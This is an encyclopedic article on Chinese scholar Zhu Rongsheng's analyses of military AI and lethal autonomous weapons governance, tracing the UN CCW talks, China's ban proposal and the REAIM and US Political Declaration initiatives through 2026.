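# Zhu Rongsheng on international rules for AI security and military AI

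## Zhu Rongsheng and the dispute over rules for military AI

Zhu Rongsheng (朱荣生), born in 1991, is a Chinese scholar of artificial intelligence and international security. He writes about how military AI affects relations between states and who should make the rules for it. Most of his work has appeared through the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

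Zhu was an assistant researcher at CISS in December 2021 and a postdoctoral fellow there in August 2022. By January 2023 he worked in the strategic planning department of Qiyuan Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. CISS listed him as an invited expert in 2023 and as a non-resident fellow in April 2024. China's National Social Science Fund, a state body, supported his project on AI's challenges to international security and the evolution of norms, and three of his 2023 works came out of it.

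Zhu has mostly written with others. In 2020 he and Chen Qi, a Tsinghua professor and later deputy director of CISS, published a magazine article on why people worry that AI will upset international security. His main solo work is *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021), a CISS report on the dangers of military AI and how China and the United States might handle them together. Zhu and Chen's newspaper article *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future* (2022) sets out and praises Chinese policy, and a 2022 paper in a computing journal deals with AI that identifies military targets. Zhu was busiest in early 2023. He wrote *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (2023), on coalitions in the UN weapons talks, with Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who teaches international relations at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and Su Shi, then an undergraduate at Chang'an University. He and Su also wrote *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*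 (2023), on trends in the governance of AI security. In March he published a long journal article with three other co-authors, which is the fullest statement of his framework. In October he commented on a UN-backed internet forum in *Can Internet Governance Ensure Multilateralism?* (2023).

The latest traceable work under Zhu's name is *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024), written with Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS. The website China-US Focus lists it under 26 April 2024.

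Zhu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his positions are of interest outside the university because of the people he associates with. In 2019 CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from different countries) on AI and security. According to Xiao and Zhu, both institutions invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments. It is unknown to what extent Zhu's own arguments reached either government this way.

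### Terms of the dispute

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegations, to negotiate on these weapons. Much of the argument there is about human control, the disputed requirement that people keep enough say over a weapon's use of force.

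Zhu and Chen call non-binding principles and codes "soft rules" and agreements with legal force "hard rules". In 2022 they saw soft rules multiplying while hard ones stayed rare. Three initiatives in 2023 fitted this pattern, as none is legally binding. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in February. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy the same month, and China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, in October.

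A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in turn and everyone ends up with more weapons and less security. In his 2021 report, Zhu says the dilemma is worse when states have little trust, few channels of communication and offensive weapons, and habitually misread each other's intentions. He then applies the idea to China and the United States under four headings. The first is speed, for which he cites a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In it, the two countries fielded large numbers of uncrewed systems in East Asia, lost control of a crisis and slid into a local war. The other three headings all concern American conduct: putting AI on aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, misjudging China's aims, and cutting technological ties without a workable policy. This use of the concept is lopsided,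 because a security dilemma requires both sides to feel threatened, and Zhu hardly considers that China's own military AI might alarm other states.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first or start an arms race. Chinese scholars treat these two conditions separately. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of how American military AI affects China–US stability, Ding and Jiang (2025) distinguish crisis stability (no pressure to strike first when tension rises) from arms-race stability (no pressure to build more weapons). AI could damage one kind of stability without damaging the other.

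### Four views of the danger

*International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing literature into four answers to the question of how much military AI threatens international security. Zhu wrote it with Feng Ziwen of the City University of Macau, Chen Qi, and Chen Jin of Tsinghua's business school, and it appeared in the Chinese journal *Forum on Science and Technology in China* in March 2023. The journal received the manuscript in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Zhu and the co-authors had drones, sensors and targeting software in mind.

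Those who fear an arms race argue that AI rivals compete for a technological lead, rather than for numbers of warheads as nuclear rivals did. Because the technology also has civilian uses and spreads easily, no lead is safe for long, so governments keep spending. Zhu had earlier put the Pentagon's AI budget at about $600 million in 2016 and $927 million in 2020. Zhu and colleagues also report the worry that Azerbaijan's successful use of drones against Armenia in 2020 would lead more states to buy them. Competition also undermines safety, since a government that thinks it is falling behind may loosen its tests and field an unreliable weapon when it ought to hesitate.

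The second body of work concerns crises. An enemy can poison an AI system's training data so that it gives false warnings. A machine's advice may be so unexpected that the other side cannot read the intention behind the move. Leaders who trust the machine too much may flaunt their forces. RAND makes a nuclear version of the argument. If AI gets better at finding and tracking the missiles a country keeps for retaliation, that country can no longer be sure they would survive an attack, and in a crisis it must choose between firing first and losing them. Other writers in the review draw the opposite conclusion from the same capability. They argue that better surveillance gives nervous governments more reliable information and helps to verify agreements, and that a state that knows its silos are visible can harden them. Both arguments are coherent, and which one holds probably depends on whether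 countries can hide their missiles and harden their silos as fast as AI gets better at finding them. The question was still open in July 2026, when CISS discussed it in the podcast *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

A third group worries about rivalry itself, and more about the contest to lead in AI than about its use as a weapon. American officials speak of leading the world in technology and defending democratic values with allies. Zhu and colleagues see this as zero-sum thinking that could split the world into two camps. They quote a 2019 warning by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, about two separate worlds, each with its own currency, internet and AI. To counter this thinking, they cite a study of scientific publishing as evidence of dependence. It found that the United States would lose a large share of its output if it cut research ties with China.

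Finally, some researchers think the danger is overrated because armies adopt new technology slowly. Their example is the US military, where filing a request to run new software takes two weeks, sharing the data needed for approval takes six months, and getting other departments to accept the system takes another six months to a year. Updates take months more. Soldiers and commanders also have to trust a system before it changes anything. Zhu and colleagues concede that this view weakens the claim that AI upsets strategic stability. But it has aged less well than the others, because slow procurement delayed the problem and was no reason to think it small. In 2026 Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told an audience at Tsinghua that machine warfare was coming, as Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*.

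### Three paths to rules

The same article describes three ways in which rules might come about. They differ mainly in who does the pushing: governments, campaigners or engineers.

Major powers could restrain themselves, as they did with nuclear arms. Zhu and colleagues take one model from the American analyst Greg Allen, who points to Washington's decision in 1969 to give up offensive biological weapons. Nuclear forces already deterred a biological attack, so the United States lost little by stopping, and it avoided developing something that might one day threaten its own territory. Two German scholars, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, suggest three options: a treaty limiting AI weapons, a non-binding code of conduct based on the laws of war, or a deal among the main powers over one type of weapon. They think states could pursue all three at once. Another proposal would favour defensive systems,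 with short range, little ammunition and limited autonomy. The authors admit that no weapon is purely defensive, which is a serious difficulty, since a ship or truck can carry a short-range system close to a target.

Campaign groups are seeking a total ban. Seven of them met in New York in October 2012 to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had 151 member organisations by the time of the article. Several of its leaders had won treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, and they hoped to succeed again by publicising the harm, shaming governments, and writing the ban into law.

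Zhu and colleagues doubt that the method will carry over, because autonomous weapons differ from landmines in three ways. There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, whereas a landmine is a definite object that a treaty can name. Landmines have modest military value, and autonomous weapons promise much more, so governments will fight harder to keep them. Landmines also had a record of killing and maiming civilians, with photographs that moved the public, while autonomous weapons had no such record.

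The last point is the weakest of the three. Zhu and Su returned to it later that month, writing that public support for a ban seemed insufficient, but the poll they cite suggests otherwise. Ipsos surveyed 28 countries in 2021 and found 61% of respondents against lethal autonomous weapons and 21% in favour. India was the only country with a majority in support. Opposition stood at 55% in the United States and 42% in China. Campaigners therefore have broad agreement, but lack people who care enough to put pressure on a government. A ban does not always require a record of victims, either. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before such weapons had caused mass injuries. The January 2023 report by Zhu and colleagues treats that ban as a victory of moral politics over power politics, but a narrow one that does not mean a total ban on autonomous weapons will follow. Its narrowness supports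 the point about definitions, because the laser ban worked by naming one effect, permanent blindness.

Engineers and scientists can also refuse to build military AI. The article's main example is Google, which was revealed in March 2018 to be working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google withdraw, and in June the head of its cloud business, Diane Greene, announced that it would not renew the contract. Zhu and colleagues take this as proof that a shared belief in AI for good can slow weapons development, but they expect nationalism and money to divide researchers. Jeff Bezos of Amazon argued that the country would be in trouble if its technology firms turned the Pentagon down. The outcome of Maven supports their doubts, since the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

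A dispute in 2026 put restraint by experts under more strain. The AI company Anthropic insisted that its model Claude should not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the US government then told the relevant agencies to phase out the company's products, as Jang recounts in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Their Governance* (2026). This time the firm itself refused, whereas at Google the staff had forced the refusal. A government with other suppliers can still respond to such a refusal by buying from them. Restraint by experts seems able to raise the cost of a weapon and delay it, but stopping one would take most of the industry acting together.

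### No dominant path, and the case against a total ban

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no single path will dominate in the short term. The paths overlap. Campaigners and arms controllers both want to keep AI from upsetting strategic stability, and some engineers build weapons while others campaign against them. The norms states finally accept will depend on a contest between moral pressure and power.

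So far the forecast has held. According to Yang, Geiss said in the same 2026 lecture that a major global convention remained unlikely in the short term, and he urged governments and industry to pursue practical dialogue instead. But the forecast was a safe one, because the authors do not say when the short term ends or what dominance would look like, so almost any mixed outcome would confirm it. In practice they also give the paths unequal weight. Their most urgent advice is that the major powers should use the present opening to agree on limits, and they end the article by calling for China–US talks, including on keeping AI out of nuclear command.

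Besides doubting a total ban's chances, they argue that adopting one rashly would inevitably hold back civilian AI and the economic growth it brings, because nobody can say exactly which technologies it would cover. They give no example or figure to support this, but there is a plausible mechanism. The software that lets a delivery drone recognise objects and find its way could also guide a weapon, so a treaty that outlawed such components would heavily affect ordinary industry.

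According to the January report by Zhu and colleagues, the ban campaign wants states to stop producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying and transferring lethal autonomous weapons. A delivery drone would remain legal. The campaign also wants the treaty to cover developers, engineers, manufacturers and suppliers, so a firm selling the same model to hospitals and armies would have to know where its product ended up. That would be a real burden, but far from enough to stop civilian AI. The best counterexample comes from the article itself, which likens AI to biological and chemical weapons technology. That technology also has civilian uses, and medicine and the chemical industry carry on because treaties ban the weapons by purpose. Whether a ban on autonomous weapons would do more damage depends on how its drafters define the banned weapons, so "inevitably" is too strong.

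The paper by Zhu and colleagues is a literature review with no new data, and they say it aims to sort out existing views, not to build a theory. They add that the rival camps are unlikely to settle their differences because most of them argue from security theory and lack empirical research. They suggest starting from particular situations. For example, an AI weapon might strike troops stationed near a dam and break the dam, flooding the people below. States could agree on rules for such a case without first defining autonomy. Verification would still be hard, since an army can feed false data to enemy sensors or mark its own bases as civilian buildings. Zhu had by then begun to gather his own evidence, and the January report on the UN talks draws on 21 interviews with members of national delegations.

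## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

In their January 2023 report, Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su try to explain why governments that all say they want human control of weapons disagree sharply about what it requires. They used papers that states submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts, the 21 interviews with delegates, and notes from six of the group's meetings, which they attended as observers.

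After 2016, delegates had argued without making progress about what counts as an autonomous, automated or intelligent weapon. The idea of human control gave them more practical questions. In June 2020, for example, two research and humanitarian bodies proposed limits on the weapon itself, limits on where armies may use it, and human supervision. The phrase "human control" remains vague, and the three authors think this let each government explain its own position.

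### Two coalitions

The United States leads the first coalition. Its delegation at first spoke of "human judgement" instead of control, and argued in April 2018 that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. It pointed to the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems, which help people aim at incoming fire. The Americans and their allies gradually accepted the word "control" under pressure from campaigners and some developing countries. In June 2021 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan submitted their first joint paper, which the authors treat as the start of the coalition.

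South Korea joined them for a second paper in March 2022, a list of voluntary principles and "good practices". Under these principles, people should supervise a weapon from design through testing to use, in a way that satisfies the laws of war, and operators should be trained. These governments saw no need for a treaty. They held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, that people had meaningful control over existing weapons, and that better technology would reduce the remaining risks.

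The other coalition wants a binding ban. It began with Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay, which had lost patience with the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states that was too varied to agree on a common position. The six submitted a joint paper in June 2021. By July 2022 the coalition had ten members and a draft for a new protocol, an additional treaty under the CCW. By December it had thirteen members, including Argentina, Nigeria and Kazakhstan. They wanted to stop the development, trade, deployment and use of lethal autonomous weapons before these could do great harm. They also wanted legal guarantees that autonomous weapons would be predictable, reliable and explainable.

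Many states fit neither description. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed in July 2022 to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su don't place China or Russia in a coalition. They mention Chinese policy once, as an example of a major power adopting ethical principles, and Russia only for trying out weapons in Syria.

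### Explaining the split

The authors give three causes for the split, one of which is defence research capacity. The United States and its allies have invested in military automation since the 1970s. They expect it to bring faster intelligence, more precise strikes and fewer casualties, and ageing societies also hope to need fewer soldiers. Countries without the data, money and equipment to build such weapons expect to fall further behind, so a treaty that restrains everyone suits them.

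This explanation is plausible, but comparing China and Russia would have tested it well. Both have large arms industries. Russia opposes a treaty, which fits the explanation, but China says it would accept a ban on a narrow class of weapons. Capacity may therefore affect how much a government is willing to ban more than whether it supports a ban at all.

Another cause is a shortage of resources for negotiating. The authors saw some poor countries send a single delegate, an intern or nobody to the talks. One diplomat told them that governing these weapons was not a priority for many countries. Delegations without enough lawyers and engineers struggle to say what level of control would be appropriate. Campaign groups help fill the gap, and some of their staff advise delegations. Officials also described resentment of rich countries that develop and spread the weapons as they please.

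But a lack of resources could just as easily make a country stay silent, and the thirteen did take part. Figures from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) give the idea modest support. The organisation, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted who spoke at the experts' session in March 2026. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. About two thirds of all states support one. The most active delegations are thus somewhat less likely to support a binding instrument, though speaking often is only a rough sign of having resources.

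The last cause is past experience of weapons tests and use. The authors recall that the United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons on Pacific islands, and that a Russian general said in 2017 that Russia had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. The Palestinian delegation feared that rich countries would develop autonomous weapons and test them elsewhere. These examples fit the coalitions badly, because none of the tests took place in the thirteen states and Russia is not in the American group. Kazakhstan would have been a better example, since it is one of the thirteen and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons there for four decades.

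Interviews are good evidence of how diplomats explain their positions and of what they have seen themselves, such as campaigners advising a delegation. But they cannot show which of the three causes mattered most, because the causes tend to occur together. A poor country often has a weak arms industry, a small delegation and reason to distrust the countries that sell it weapons. The report also does not name the 21 delegates' countries, and the two interviews it cites individually date from April 2017, four years before either coalition submitted its first joint paper.

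Separating the causes would require comparing countries that differ in only some of these respects. Argentina and 22 other states (2022) submitted a joint paper on human control that allows a first comparison. Twelve of the thirteen signed it, but so did Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand and Switzerland, which are rich enough to afford diplomats but are not major military powers. Their support suggests that having few advanced weapons to lose matters more than poverty, although public opinion or a tradition of humanitarian diplomacy could also explain it.

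### Human control in very fast warfare

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su worry most about what they call *jisuzhan*, or "hyperwar": fighting too fast for people to react. To keep their advantage, major powers may leave more decisions to fire to machines. The authors expect this to cause accidents in three ways:

- An army rushes an unreliable system into service, and it malfunctions in a complicated battle.
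- Commanders come to depend on machine advice and follow it into a bad decision.
- A weapon mistakes a dam, power station or hospital for a legitimate target. The major powers have not agreed which sensitive targets AI weapons must leave alone.

Studies of air defence systems already provide evidence of the problem with machine advice. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss, Qiao-Franco and colleagues, 2023) draws on these studies to report that operators often have only a short time to veto an attack. They also lack a working understanding of how the machine reaches its decisions, a sufficient picture of the situation, and the ability to question its output. The American delegation had used such systems as examples of machines helping people, but if the studies are right, the people operating them can have very little control.

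The UN talks are poorly suited to dealing with this. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that the experts' draft text covers weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, but not AI that only advises a human. Yet advice can come too fast for a person to check. The *Guardian*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), cited media investigations reporting that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not affect such a system as long as a person approved each strike.

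### The forecast and the 2026 Review Conference

The three authors forecast, without giving a date, that moral pressure from the thirteen states and the campaigners might produce a new protocol. They expected that it would probably not require strict human control.

In 2023 the CCW's members told the Group of Governmental Experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed these elements in a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later Automated Decision Research counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In den Bosch later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

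Some governments agreed to the text only because they thought it committed them to little. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also did not want the work to become the basis for a binding treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the September report heavily watered down.

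The CCW's Review Conference, which was to decide the next steps, opened in Geneva on 16 November. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating it within a year. Of these seven, only Panama belonged to the original thirteen.

The CCW works by consensus, however, so any member can block a decision. As Løvold recounts, the majority gave up one demand after another during the final night. They first replaced "protocol" with "instrument", keeping a presumption that it would become a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At around 2 a.m. the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3.30. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".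 They are to do so by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and have not committed to binding rules.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the *Guardian* accused Russia of deliberate stalling but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. Russia's refusal seems to have decided the outcome on the final night, though the United States did not want binding rules either. Reuters (2026) had reported in March that both countries considered existing law sufficient.

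There is therefore no new protocol yet, though the next two years of talks could still produce one. The authors' doubts about strict human control look well founded, since the new mandate does not even guarantee prohibitions. Their account of the obstacles has held up less well. They described a contest between the thirteen and the American group and did not discuss the consensus rule. Support for negotiations later spread far beyond the thirteen, and Russia, which belongs to neither coalition, could still block them.

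The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, asked the secretary-general in 2023 to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, and a 2024 resolution arranged consultations. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum reports in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that 156 states voted in favour, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Such resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can call a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

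Bode and colleagues argued in 2023 for a process outside the CCW, even if China, Russia and the United States did not join. Otherwise, they reasoned, the practices of the armies using these weapons would determine what counts as acceptable. Researchers at SIPRI warn that an agreement would have limited effect without the large military powers, and that the CCW is one of the few places where those powers still discuss arms control. The November result strengthens the case for going elsewhere, because the CCW could not get those powers to agree to rules either, but a treaty without them would still not restrict the most important arsenals.

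### What China would ban

China supports a binding treaty in principle. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs favoured negotiating one "when the conditions are mature", once states had agreed on a working description of the weapons and on what to regulate. The following month China (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum.

The weapons it would prohibit are a small group. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the government divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It proposes a legal ban on weapons that have all of five characteristics, a list that *China's position on autonomous weapons* traces back to 2018:

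- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims whatever the conditions or target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

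Mako criticizes the ban for applying only to weapons that meet every condition. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself would be exempt if it had an off switch or did not learn. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon they could neither stop nor predict, so the ban would prohibit little that armies want.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses a much wider working description, which includes any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The comparison is not entirely fair to China, because this description covers everything under discussion, while the five characteristics describe only what China would ban.

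China defends its approach by arguing that autonomy in one part of an operation, such as reconnaissance, need not harm civilians, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and the peaceful use of the technology. It also argues that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and perhaps no result. China would still regulate the other, "acceptable" weapons. They must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with the laws of war. Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, repeated the demand for human control at the UN in October 2026, as reported in China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

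This is a reasonable defence of having two categories, which the seven European states also wanted. But the Europeans would ban any lethal weapon that is completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, even if it does not learn or kill indiscriminately. China would let each government choose its own measures for the "acceptable" weapons, so nobody outside would check whether people really controlled them. China's categories also leave a gap, because a weapon that nobody can recall but that does not learn is not "acceptable" and does not meet the conditions for a ban.

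These are the government's views. In their report, Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su neither adopt nor criticise the five characteristics. Like China in its paper, they are interested in the blinding-laser ban and prefer to start with ethical norms. China treats the laser ban as a model for its own proposal, but the three authors are more sceptical, noting that armies might still use high-energy lasers against satellites.

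According to the *Guardian* account relayed by Bot Mutiny, China was among the states at the November conference that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. China risked little by taking this position while Russia was blocking a protocol, and the position does not show which weapons China would give up.

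## Responsible military AI: the US-backed initiatives and the Chinese view

The Dutch government held the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. More than 2,000 people from 100 countries attended. Zhu and Su reviewed the event five weeks later in their CISS report on the governance of AI security. They observed that officials there focused more on how armies should behave than on which weapons to forbid. They also accused the United States of using such rules to push China aside.

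### From weapons to conduct

A rule about conduct covers how an army tests a weapon, who may authorise its use and what training its operators need, without forbidding the weapon itself. At the end of the summit Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, said that arms control had traditionally dealt with capabilities and technology, but that recent discussions dealt more with what counts as responsible behaviour. She thought this approach necessary. American officials likewise spoke against the irresponsible use of force and insisted that their own AI equipment complied with the rules.

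Zhu and Su offer three possible reasons for the change. Experts have not defined the relevant terms and technologies clearly enough to say which arms a treaty should control. Technologically strong states may want to secure their lead before they accept limits on equipment. And whoever first develops the language and technical tools of "responsible AI" will have more say over later rules.

Unclear definitions are the best supported of these reasons, since the UN delegates had spent years on definitions. Zhu and Su add that some states know more about the weapons than others. A small state can afford a drone, but large powers have the research money, realistic exercises and battlefield data to find out how well it works.

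The evidence that strong states are protecting a lead is weaker. At the opening forum, Agnès Callamard, secretary-general of Amnesty International, called for strict arms control as soon as possible because war is dirty. The Dutch general Onno Eichelsheim agreed that war is dirty but said the Netherlands would have to adopt military AI if its rivals were moving ahead quickly with it. Zhu and Su conclude that advanced countries have little wish to disarm first. But Eichelsheim was describing a fear of falling behind, which a country can have whether or not it leads.

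A few months later, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology, made a remark that supports the point about writing norms first. He said that NATO's ethical principles for AI closely resembled the Pentagon's and that this was no accident, the US Air Force's Air Education and Training Command reported. China has a similar interest in shaping the rules. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, an Indian analysis of China's 2021 position paper, argues that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible international player.

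The change was also less complete than Zhu and Su suggest. Governments kept negotiating over weapons at the UN, and support for a binding instrument grew after 2023. Rules of conduct have developed alongside those talks.

### The charge of exclusion

Zhu and Su argue that the United States and Europe use soft rules to gain an advantage, and use their dominance of international bodies to build small circles that shut China out. They examine the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; the G20, which includes China; and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of G7 discussions. The G7 members, Australia and India are at the core of all three, while China and Russia take part only in the G20's AI principles. Zhu and Su admit that a small core makes agreement easier, but say it sidelines other countries' proposals.

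Zhu and Su trace the G20's AI principles to recommendations that the OECD published in May 2019. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, welcomed the recommendations as the first common AI principles of the United States and like-minded democracies. Zhu and Su find that the text largely matched the tone of an American executive order on AI. The G20 then adopted it, so China accepted principles that it had little part in writing.

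The Global Partnership on AI is a weaker example, even in Zhu and Su's account. France and Canada proposed it, and the White House objected that its rules would be too cautious and would duplicate the OECD's work. Cédric O, the French digital minister, tried to persuade Kratsios by arguing that Western countries needed common rules to keep them from adopting a Chinese model, such as using AI to control the population. Washington eventually joined. Zhu and Su say it did so because it feared losing control of the rules and saw a chance to misrepresent Chinese AI. O's argument was certainly aimed at China, but he was speaking for France, in support of a plan the Americans had resisted.

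Both bodies deal mainly with civilian AI. On the military side, Zhu and Su point to NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the Quad, which links the United States with Japan, India and Australia. NATO's AI strategy promotes common technical standards and systems that work together. The Five Eyes countries planned to test AI on shared platforms, partly with NATO. China cannot join these groups, but any alliance needs rules for its own members, and countries can still make wider rules alongside them.

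The charge is most convincing as a complaint about drafting, because Washington and its partners agree on a text among themselves and then invite other states to accept it. Some governments outside this group seem to share the complaint. According to the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, which summarises states' views without naming them, one concern was that existing initiatives had not considered every relevant state's views. Several states also rejected the idea of norms for "responsible" development and use, because there was no consensus on it.

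### Who endorsed the REAIM documents

China was free to sign all three REAIM documents, and it signed one.

| Summit and document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague 2023, Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul 2024, Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña 2026, Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the 45.

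Zhu and Su report that more than 60 countries endorsed the 2023 document but do not mention that China was one of them, an important omission in a report about exclusion. Chinese experts also attended the later Seoul summit, where CISS brought a group at the invitation of South Korea's foreign ministry and ran its own session with speakers from Peking University, the UN's disarmament research institute and Anthropic (CISS 2024).

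China objected in Seoul mainly to a passage on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. As Fortune (2024) quoted it, the passage called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of these weapons. China also declined to sign the Pathways to Action in A Coruña in February 2026, but RSIS notes that they contain no such commitment, so the Seoul objection does not explain this refusal. Three other nuclear powers, Britain, France and Pakistan, signed.

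The Pathways would have required little of a signatory. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* describes them as 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command and robust testing. States would share information about national oversight only where this was consistent with national security. China's delegate, Li Chijiang, presented the idea of "human-centered" military AI at the summit and told countries to give up their obsession with absolute military advantage, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China thus took part in the discussion but did not endorse its result. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that the United States and China had also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

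REAIM is hard to describe as an American project. The Netherlands and South Korea founded it and later took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. The United States voted for their resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The second resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations does not list China among the states that opposed it or abstained. That resolution led to a meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

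### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration, at the Hague summit. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the final version of November 2023 and comment on each paragraph. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop it. It covers every military use of AI, from weapons to payroll, and lists ten measures that states should take:

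- Adopt and carry out the principles throughout the armed forces.
- Take steps such as legal reviews to keep the use of AI lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians.
- Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences.
- Minimise unintended bias.
- Make sure that staff take appropriate care.
- Let the army's own staff inspect the data, methods and design.
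- Train users to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily.
- Give each system explicit, well-defined uses.
- Test it rigorously throughout its life, and monitor systems that go on learning.
- Build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch the system off.

Endorsing states promise to apply these measures, publish their commitment with "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out, and support other efforts at responsible use. They also promise to keep talking to each other, refine the measures and promote them abroad, though none of these promises is legally binding.

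At the launch, a State Department official said that every signatory would agree to involve humans in any use of nuclear weapons, according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). The November text has no such clause. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) had already called the launch version an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

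The number of endorsing states grew from 32 at the start of November 2023 to 45 by the middle of the month. China was not among them, Amber Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Analysts told the newspaper that Beijing preferred multilateral discussion to limits on its military options. By March 2024 there were 54 endorsing states. The State Department hosted a meeting of these states that month, where they planned three working groups, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

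The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. The endorsing states can still follow the measures on their own. In April 2025 Austria told the UN that, as co-chairs of the group on oversight, it and Germany had been promoting the exchange of good practice. The Pentagon's priorities have changed. Its AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" and accepts "any lawful use" of the technology.

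In its *Explanation of vote* on the 2025 UN resolution, the US delegation rejected any attempt by the UN to control AI. It called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI and boasted that the US military had been the first to adopt ethical principles for AI. It welcomed talks outside the UN but did not mention the Declaration.

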